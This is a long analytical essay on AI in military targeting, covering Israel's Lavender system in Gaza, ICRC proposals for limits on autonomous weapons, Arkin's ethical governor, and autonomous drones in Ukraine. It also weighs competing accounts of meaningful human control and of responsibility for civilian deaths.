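Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in the directives. The IDF says its procedures also require assessing the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, not by category. It says it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. Commanders judge this by what they know before the strike, not by the result. In its statement, the IDF accuses Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in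 homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and using civilians as shields. It also says it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation that June, presenting its data tools as a way to make operations more precise. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* quotes the IDF's explanation that the tools "do not generate orders for strikes" and that an authorised officer must approve an analyst's findings. In a Washington Post article reprinted by the NZ Herald, the IDF also said the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage.

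The Israeli military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, in a conflict it called unprecedented, while maintaining that its methods stayed lawful. It also confirmed to the Guardian that it drops unguided bombs, but said that aircraft systems calculate the release point and that "the clear majority" of its munitions are precision-guided. It denied that it was policy for units to rely on Lavender alone and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. It did not answer the New York Times's questions about the model for counting civilians.

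The description of Lavender as a database has some support. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team that it is a database listing suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. The wider denial is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of the artificial intelligence centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a tool that ranks people by their likeness to known militants. He said officers had used it in 2021 and set the threshold themselves. He did not call it Lavender, but a tool of this kind tries to predict who is a militant. The accounts would be consistent if one program produced the scores and the database stored them.

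The directives show what analysts were supposed to do, but the officers complain that analysts did something else. Records of how long each approval took and how many targets analysts refused would help settle whether they followed the directives. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence institute, says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. It suggests, on the available evidence, that the tools served speed more than accuracy.

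### The arithmetic of error at scale

None of the reported figures has independent confirmation, so the results below hold only if the figures are right.

- people wrongly marked: 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700
- time for all approvals: 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

The figure of 3,700 counts people marked, not people killed, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. It is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 people (its size is not public), the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. A lower threshold would probably have raised the error rate, as would months in which people were displaced and swapped phones. The sample also tested affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included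 civil defence workers. The law may therefore have protected more than 10 per cent of the people marked.

Misidentifying a target also distorts the proportionality judgement. Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill ten civilians alongside one militant, but the supposed militant is a civilian with a second-hand phone. The strike then kills eleven civilians for no military advantage, while the form still lists ten, which is within the limit.

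At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour shifts could have approved the whole list in three days. At an hour each, a hundred officers working ten hours a day would have needed 37 days. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets, so longer checks were possible, though they would have slowed the bombing. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day. Fifty 20-second checks take less than 17 minutes, which suggests that lack of time was not the only reason the checks were so short. B.'s explanation was that officers had come to trust the system.

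Multiplying the limit of 20 deaths per strike by the 37,000 targets on the list gives 740,000 deaths, nearly a third of Gaza's population. Nobody predicted or authorised that total, but it shows how little a limit per strike restrains the overall toll when the supply of targets is almost unlimited. The daily limit of 500 would have restrained the toll, at least on paper, but it lasted two days. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have seen even that limit as a quota.

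### Looser limits or faster targeting?

+972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation of the Gospel, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, listed looser limits on civilian casualties and automated target generation as separate factors, but later accounts often merge them. The order allowing 20 deaths came within hours of the Hamas attack, about two weeks before the army reportedly gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists, so reliance on those lists cannot have caused the order.

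The looser rules could be deadly without any new software. Israel had known Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, for years. When it struck his home in 2014, it first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and nobody died. The order of 7 October 2023 made such roof warnings optional. Three days later a one-ton bomb killed him and, according to his brother, 20 members of his family. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made the general point to The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

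That explains the deaths around a correctly identified target, but not the number of targets. According to 11 officers and officials, the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Without automated tools, it could hardly have gone on to search for tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters, and under the old limits it could not have bombed most of them at home. B. said attacks became very difficult when his limit briefly fell to five, because a whole family at home put a strike over it.

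| Harm | What looser limits explain | What speed and automation explain |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives who die with a real low-ranking fighter | Why officers could approve the strike | Why there were so many such strikes |
| More than 100 deaths in a strike on a senior commander | Most of it, since senior generals or politicians accepted the toll | Little, because elite units had more time to find these targets |
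| An attack on a civilian whom the software took for a militant | Why his family's presence did not stop it | The mistaken identity, and the failure to catch it |
| More people in a house than the estimate showed | Little, if the estimate was low enough to pass the old limits too | Crude counts, and gaps of hours between the count and the strike |

Many strikes needed both causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the deaths each produced. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software also gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". B.'s testimony lends this some support, since he said the machine's coldness made the work easier. He also said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a real argument for using such a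 system, but Lavender's reported errors came partly from choices people made about its training data and threshold.

In the netzpolitik.org interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law. For particular strikes, much depends on how the unit used Lavender. An officer who waited to hear a man describe his own role in Hamas's military wing applied a much stricter standard than one who accepted the man's name on the list as sufficient.

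## Can a weapon apply a limit on civilian harm after launch?

In Gaza, an officer approved each strike after software had proposed the target. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon has to approve the attack earlier, without knowing the exact target, time or place. The ICRC concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. That judgement has to allow for any change the commander could reasonably foresee between activation and impact. No staff could realistically do this for a weapon that roams a city for a day. The commander can make the task smaller by setting limits before launch. Engineers have also proposed leaving part of it to the weapon, by building in a check that can stop it from firing.

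### Limits set before launch

The invented town square used earlier to explain cutoff values shows how much a limit can help. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition with a 15-metre radius to wait there for a military vehicle, without knowing when the vehicle will arrive. The commander has to plan on the market-day figure of about 14 casualties, which is above the cutoff of 10. If the munition works only at night and switches itself off at dawn, the commander can plan on 2. Five munitions over a town with five such squares could cause about 70 casualties on market day, unless the commander also limits how many may attack.

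The ICRC wants a treaty to impose such limits. Each limit rules out some possible strikes, so staff have fewer to assess.

| Limit | What staff no longer have to foresee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Deliberate attacks on anything outside the target profile | A civilian object matches the profile |
| Area | Who lives or works beyond the boundary | The weapon loses its way and crosses it |
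| Duration | Changes after the weapon switches off, such as the end of the school day | People arrive in the first few minutes |
| Number of attacks | A long run of repeated mistakes | The one permitted attack is a mistake |
| Absence of civilians | Most of the proportionality judgement | Someone has stayed behind or comes in unseen |

Armed forces already apply many of these limits. They use autonomous weapons mostly against military hardware in places without civilians, sometimes behind barriers. A warship's crew therefore has little need to forecast civilian harm when it uses a defensive gun on the open sea. According to the ICRC, many of the weapons are also fixed in place, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC sees a recent trend towards loosening these limits.

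The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains a stricter proposal, which earlier drafts of the expert group's text had included, to let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank remains a military object whoever is driving it, but other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and they can lose that status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same to a sensor in both cases.

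This limit would reduce commanders' military options. A house that serves as a headquarters can be a lawful target, but a commander would need to attack it with a weapon that a person aims. The limit also would not settle whether an attack is proportionate, because a tank can be parked beside a clinic.

The ICRC wants a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is a lawful target at launch may be wounded or surrendering by the time the weapon arrives, and the law then protects him.

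Clearing civilians out of the area can put anyone who stays at greater risk, even though it seems like the safest limit. Maya Brehm, writing for the British organisation Article 36 in 2019, warned that people inside such a zone might have to show that they are not targets, although the law puts that burden on the attacker. A commander may also wrongly believe the area is empty, because people move during a war, as the Malaka family's relatives did in Gaza City.

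### A check inside the weapon

The best-known design for a weapon that can block its own attack is the "ethical governor", developed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and in 2009 the team described a prototype that ran in simulation. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the parts of the robot that carry it out, and it works in five steps.

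1. The governor takes in the proposed attack, sensor data, outside intelligence and two sets of constraints. One set encodes the laws of war, and changing it requires special "two-key" permission. The other encodes the rules of engagement for the mission. The perception software labels each object, for example as a combatant or non-combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty to the label.
2. It converts these data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". If the certainty about a target falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack.
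3. It compares the statements with the constraints. One breached prohibition is enough to stop the attack. Even if no prohibition applies, at least one rule must positively require force, so the default is to hold fire.
4. It estimates the harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it looks for release points from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards those that breach a prohibition, and calculates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest. It keeps the least harmful option and compares it with a table of acceptable harm. If the harm is too high, it tries a less effective weapon.
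5. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack and reports which constraint was the obstacle, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

The table in the fourth step works rather like a cutoff that varies with the target. Each target has a level of military necessity from 1 to 5. At level 1, an attack may go ahead only if the governor predicts no collateral damage. Level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows even high damage. The designers described these values as purely hypothetical.

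In one simulated mission, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone detected a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the expected harm was within the limit for that target.

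Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that the system would also send a message after the action to military lawyers who review attacks. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the system, and said researchers in his position get "little or no feedback".

### Can software judge what is excessive?

The governor can apply its table only after people have rated the target's military importance. Military advantage has no natural unit, and it can change while the weapon is in the air. A convoy rated level 2 in the morning may matter much more if it turns out to be carrying air defence missiles, and much less if its crew is trying to surrender. The top level of the table also raises a legal problem. The proportionality rule bans excessive harm for every target, so no target is important enough to justify an unlimited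 number of civilian deaths.

Brehm objects more broadly that designs like the governor, which she calls a prime example of an "imaginary techno-fix", treat legal judgement as if it were computation. Whether someone is taking a direct part in the fighting depends on the circumstances, so detecting a rifle does not establish that the person holding it is a lawful target. A programmed rule about rifles would apply to a farmer guarding his sheep as well as to a fighter.

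Even well-written rules fail if the sensor data are wrong. The governor's designers named accurate target recognition, including a measure of its uncertainty, as a major assumption of their research. If the software labels the farmer a combatant with high certainty, the robot will kill him even if every later step works as intended. An interview in GZERO Media describes recognition software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the mistake made the people involved wary of delegating the decision. The harm calculation has the same weakness because it depends on knowing who is inside nearby buildings. A governor that used the Israeli army's occupancy model could have approved the strike on the Malaka family's house.

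Arkin agrees that this is "no simple task", but argues that robots should be judged against human performance. Soldiers also struggle to tell who is a legitimate target in the confusion of battle. He expects that future robots may do better, but does not claim that existing ones can. In a later paper for the United Nations, Arkin argues that a human is still in the loop at the highest level, because an autonomous robot, like a soldier, acts only in support of a mission that someone has assigned.

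This is a fair answer to the complaint that the governor will sometimes be wrong, but it is less convincing on proportionality. People have no unit for military advantage either, but an investigator can ask a commander why the harm seemed acceptable, while the governor's log would record only which line of the table it applied. Software mistakes also spread further, because a fault in recognition software is present in every copy of the weapon, while one soldier's bad judgement affects only the attacks he takes part in.

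### Why a good test score is not enough

Arkin's standard requires a comparison of error rates, and the obvious place to get a machine's error rate is a test. The following example is invented. Suppose a recogniser flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones, and the weapon treats every flagged vehicle as a target. The share of its targets that are civilian is:

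civilian share = civilian vehicles flagged ÷ all vehicles flagged

| Vehicles in the area | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 180 civilian | 19 | 9 | 32% |
| 2 military, 198 civilian | 1.9 on average | 9.9 on average | about 84% |

The recogniser classifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly in both rows, and only the traffic differs. The second row could describe the same road an hour after launch, when most of the military column has driven away. The weapon would have the same test certificate, but most of its targets would now be civilian.

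The civilian share would fall to 5 per cent only if the recogniser wrongly flagged no more than about 1 civilian vehicle in 180 in the first case, and about 1 in 2,000 in the second. Engineers can make the software stricter, but it will then miss more military vehicles. Checking again with the same camera may not help much, because a civilian lorry that resembles an army lorry the first time will probably resemble one the second time.

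Limits set before launch directly affect this calculation. If the area contains no civilian vehicles, the weapon cannot target one, however poor its recogniser is. A short mission leaves less time for the mix of traffic to change. A cap of one attack limits the total harm, but the vehicle the weapon hits could still easily be civilian.

Test accuracy alone therefore cannot show that an attack is lawful. A lawyer would also need to know how many civilian vehicles use the road at that hour and whether the test conditions resembled those of the attack. Even when the recogniser correctly identifies an army lorry, someone has to consider whether civilians are near it.

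### Drones without a link in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have a reason to remove the drone's operator, because the enemy can jam a pilot's radio link. dev.ua points out that a drone without a link gives electronic warfare units no channel to suppress or take over. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until now the two armies had used machine vision at scale only at the end of an attack, to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. Such a drone can finish its attack without a link.

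A Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have chosen its final target by itself. Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators say it did. The attack killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

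The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, civilian products that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. The data on the minicomputers was unencrypted, and investigators said they found terrain images that could keep the drone on course and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

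The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would show the same signs. The code is the best evidence that software chose among objects, and the public has to rely on the Ukrainian investigators for its contents. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the module in each. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although officials said experts had examined its computer. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware mentions an examination by anyone neutral.

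Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software was apparently looking for propane tanks there. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target. Tom's Hardware reports that it hit the wall of an apartment building, close to people sheltering below. If that is right, the victims died because the drone flew badly in an inhabited area and nobody could call it off without a link, not because the recogniser mistook them for a target.

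Russia could argue that the drone was not autonomous under the expert group's definition, because people had chosen the station and the software chose only the aimpoint. A critic could answer that the operators had named a place and a class of object and left the drone to pick the individual tank, much as a Harpy picks a radar. Both the code and the operators' orders matter for that dispute, and nobody outside the Russian forces has described the orders.

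The operators seem to have kept the area small and the type of target narrow. But civilians were present, and a petrol station is not military by nature. In the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble*, a defence expert says Ukrainian troops still rely "heavily" on commercial stations behind the front. Russia might therefore claim that military use had made this station a military objective. The ICRC's proposal would rule out an autonomous attack on it even if the claim were true. An attacker using a weapon that a person aims could still make the claim, but would have to weigh the harm to drivers and neighbours.

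The software used in Zaporizhzhia seems only to have looked for shapes that resembled propane tanks, although analysts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) said such attacks leave machines to interpret the laws of war. None of the published accounts describes a check for civilians or an estimate of harm, so the drone was very different from Arkin's design. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* notes that developers typically train such systems to recognise broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person". The category "person" does not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

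Tom's Hardware reports that Russia put the V2U, a loitering munition in combat use since February 2025, through months of self-targeting trials before it began AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May 2026. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have responded by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A test on ordinary images would not show how a recogniser performs around such sheeting, or what it would attack instead.

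Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an earlier, unconfirmed test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which drones in a "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

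The evidence for those deaths is thin. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which relays reporting by New Scientist, says there was apparently no video of what the drones attacked. Human-piloted drones later flew over and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and the testers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. The soldiers were near a heavily contested town and could have died in some other way. Defence company representatives also told New Scientist that the Ukrainian government bans artificial intelligence in the final stage of an interception. If so, the tests in Crimea were either an exception or a sign that the policy is changing.

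### Does autonomy reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out how often people attack the wrong target. CNA, an American research organisation, made a version of this argument. It found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan (CNA 2018). CNA wrote the paper under a US Navy contract, but the paper does not state government policy.

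In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province who had come under attack every day for a week saw what looked like people digging on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack that followed killed one and wounded four. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, imagery analysts told a drone crew there were children in a convoy, but the ground force that decided to attack never learned of it. Helicopters attacked the convoy and caused 23 civilian casualties.

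An unmanned weapon could in principle hold its fire in such cases, since no soldier's life would depend on shooting first. CNA does not show that it would have. The weapon's recogniser would have detected figures with metal tools on a ridge that fighters had used before, and they might have matched a profile built from earlier attacks. In Uruzgan, software might have passed on the report about children more reliably than the crew did, but a decision-support system could do that too.

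In one of CNA's own examples, the machine made the first mistake. In Iraq in April 2003, the software of the American Patriot air defence system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the launchers to operating mode without checking the track, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. CNA reasonably attributes the failure partly to the operator.

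The fall in civilian casualties that CNA documents in Afghanistan came from human work done earlier in the targeting cycle. After 2009, the NATO-led force studied normal daily life in an area before operations, so that soldiers were less likely to mistake routine activity for a threat. Planners also placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, and its missions did not appear to become less effective. This is good evidence for careful preparation and supports limits before launch, but it doesn't show that civilians are safer when nobody makes the final decision.

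CNA draws a similar lesson about preparation and wants governments to consider human control across the whole cycle, not just at the moment of firing. It also recommends using artificial intelligence for tasks other than firing, such as studying daily routines, improving collateral damage estimates and forecasting damage to civilian infrastructure. These uses could address some of the gaps in existing estimates without an autonomous weapon.

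CNA proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit people or objects by mistake. If autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as a feasible precaution. CNA also warns that following the rules is not enough to prevent harm. It cites an early study in which self-driving cars were never at fault but crashed five times as often as ordinary cars.

CNA bases its case on human errors. Neither CNA nor the accounts from Ukraine give measured error rates for autonomous weapons in combat. International Business Times reports developers' claim that self-targeting drones can be more precise than a remote pilot, but a drone can precisely hit a propane tank that it should not have attacked. A fair comparison with human operators would also have to match the places and targets, because pilots and soldiers have had to make decisions around villages and crowded roads, where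 armed forces have seldom used autonomous weapons. A lower rate of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons could reflect only that difference.

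## What would make human control of a weapon meaningful?

Many critics of autonomous weapons want people to control each attack however well the machine performs, and they usually call this "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the campaigning organisation Article 36, which used it in April 2013 to close what it saw as a loophole in British policy.

### The loophole behind the phrase

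Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasts ministers' promise to Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control with a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. It considered this legal as long as someone could show that the software properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other rules.

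Both statements can be true if setting the limits of a mission counts as control. A British minister relied on roughly that idea two months later, saying in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that a person always set the parameters. Article 36 had already argued that nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters, so promising that much control would not rule out any weapon.

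It therefore asked for control "over individual attacks" and named some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, why a particular object has come up as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

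The phrase also excludes a person who is present but has no real influence. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer signals. The philosopher Peter Asaro gives the example of a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. This person knows nothing about any of the shots. The officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds checking that Lavender's target was a man knew only a little more than the person in Asaro's example.

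### Three accounts of control

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from how people use weapons now. They think a definition of meaningful human control is useless if hardly anyone in the history of war has met it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons, had demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can stop a rock after throwing it.

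Their own test case is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has seconds to decide and depends entirely on sensors and computers, yet still has control, because he combines the sensor data with what he knows about the missile, the target and the situation. They derive three conditions from cases like this:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
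2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its users, so that they can control it effectively.

No single person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the lawyers and staff who approved it, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

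In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from leaving the house to help an injured person sees the reason to go but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its users and its designers together as one such process, and they set two conditions for it.

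The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Applied to children at a target, it comes to this:

- if children were present, the system would register them;
- if no children were present, it would not.

The system must also change its behaviour accordingly. A good score is not enough, because software can succeed by responding to the wrong thing. For example, one image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies very well, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs.

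The other condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person who helped design or use the system and understood it well enough to answer for it. A drunk driver may be in no state to avoid a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who cannot override a system to avoid a collision may be to blame if he could have checked it beforehand. If he could not, the engineers may be responsible.

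This account is more permissive than it looks. The reasons the system tracks may belong to a designer or legislator rather than the operator, and they may be bad. A weapon that faithfully carried out a murderous policy could meet both conditions. The two philosophers accept this and say that control is necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good.

Ekelhof looks for human control across the whole targeting process rather than in the weapon or at the moment of firing. She attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners. She found that people select targets in several phases, starting with political guidance before the targeting cycle begins, and that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. Software that filters the data an analyst sees can therefore affect who dies as much as software that fires a weapon.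 Each person or program in the chain limits the choices of the next. New technology might give people more control by providing clearer information, or it might leave nobody accountable if commanders introduce it without working out how their staff's tasks will change.

### A ship's gun and a drone over a town

Two cases in Article 36's paper best show how these accounts differ. One is a ship's anti-missile gun, such as Phalanx. The other is the drone from the British doctrine note, here sent to search a town for military vehicles and attack them. Horowitz and Scharre discuss defensive guns directly, while the other entries in the table apply each account to the case.

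| Account | Ship's gun on the open sea | Drone searching a town |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled: the crew set its rules, decide when to activate it and can switch it off | Controlled only if the information used at launch is still good when the drone attacks |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled if it reliably tells missiles from friendly aircraft and someone understands when it cannot | Not controlled if it recognises vehicles but ignores the people beside them |
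| Ekelhof | Depends on who wrote the rules of engagement and who judged that the threat justified automatic mode | Depends on who chose the vehicle type, the area and the hour, and on what intelligence |

Suppose the staff watch the town for a week, find that the main square is always empty between two and three in the morning, and release a well-tested drone for that hour. This seems to satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. Then a family drives in and stops beside an army lorry, and the drone attacks the lorry. The drone could not respond to the family, so it failed to track a reason that its commander certainly had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold of reliability, so they might still excuse the system as a whole if the week of watching made such a failure rare enough, but they do not say where the threshold lies.

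In the reverse case, a careless commander releases a drone over a town he knows nothing about, but its software is good enough to detect civilians and hold fire. The drone tracks the right reasons, though they are mostly its designers' reasons. On Horowitz and Scharre's account, the commander lacked control because he made no informed decision. Article 36 would agree, since nobody considered the individual attack. The disagreement is about what control is for. If it is meant to protect the people in the town, the good software matters most, but if it is meant to make somebody answerable, the commander's ignorance is a failure even when nobody dies.

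Ekelhof's approach gives no verdict in either case. Of the three approaches, it is the most useful for investigating where control was lost. An official deciding whether a weapon may enter service would get more help from either of the other two.

The ship's gun is not a completely clear case either. The American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 were also air defences with a crew on duty. Horowitz and Scharre cite those incidents as a real example of a failure for which nobody may be responsible.

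### Who answers for a mistake?

The most common argument for requiring human control is that autonomous weapons could create a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version in 2007. He argued that if an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, it seems unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for something they could neither predict nor prevent, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable behaviour of a machine he could not understand, and that victims would find it hard to win civil claims against developers.

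Military lawyers answer that the law already deals with commanders who do not pull the trigger. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, both officers who taught at the US Naval War College, compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines. The commander gives the platoon a mission and its goals, and the Marines choose how to carry it out within the law, the rules of engagement and their standing orders. Cherry and Johnson conclude that existing law and responsible national policy provide enough command and control over autonomous weapons too.

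The comparison is weak in one respect, because a drone cannot commit a crime. Command responsibility extends liability for a subordinate's crime, such as a Marine's murder of a prisoner, to a superior, so the doctrine does not apply to a drone. The commander is still liable for his own decision to launch, and that liability covers a good deal. If he releases a weapon over a town without knowing how it behaves there, he has acted recklessly, and the weapon's unpredictability is evidence against him rather than an excuse.

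This leaves accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which also happen with ordinary weapons, as may have happened in Mosul. Responsibility is harder to assign when dozens of people each made a small, defensible decision about training data, thresholds, maps or timing. Naming one officer in advance as responsible would not solve this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming someone who had none of these would be unfair and would probably fail in court. Command responsibility can therefore fill most of the responsibility gap, but only if commanders have had the testing, training and time to know what they are releasing.

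### Does it matter who, or what, does the killing?

The dignity argument for human control would apply even if the weapons made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about these weapons in a 2013 report. Horowitz and Scharre cite him for the view that people should make such moral judgements even if machines could make them lawfully. Asaro derives the need for human control partly from the right to dignity in the Geneva Conventions. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that a weapon that identifies people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data points.

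One reply to the dignity argument is that remote bombing is no more respectful. A crew that bombs a set of coordinates at night knows nothing about the people underneath. The Malaka family in Gaza City were also data points, in a strike process that people ran. Heyns's supporters could answer that in such a strike at least one person was able to ask who was in the house and refuse to go on. That difference is real, but it helps the victims only if the person has the time and information to ask. So anyone who accepts the dignity argument should also object to many strikes that humans approve.

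If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as human crews did in the same conditions, insisting on human crews would mean accepting more civilian deaths to keep machines from doing the killing. The civilians at risk might well prefer the weapon that was less likely to kill them. Human Rights Watch would reject the premise, because it doubts that machines can ever match people at reading a situation. Neither side can prove its case without combat data.

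The dignity argument also has a limited scope, since it gives no reason to control a gun that shoots at unmanned missiles. This may be why Human Rights Watch wants a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The public seems to make a similar distinction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of artificial intelligence. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were not generally more hostile to the other uses. These results suggest that the objection is widespread and fairly specific, though they can't show that it is right.

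### Does the law need a human judge?

Article 36 makes a legal argument for human control that goes beyond the difficulty of programming proportionality. Nobody can say exactly where expected civilian harm becomes excessive, so individuals have to decide, and the law develops as people argue about their decisions. Customary law also depends on people repeatedly choosing to comply, which means something only if they could have chosen not to. A weapon could make that choice only if it were free to commit war crimes, and nobody wants to build such a weapon. On this view, handing the decision to software would change what the law is, even if the software's results were good.

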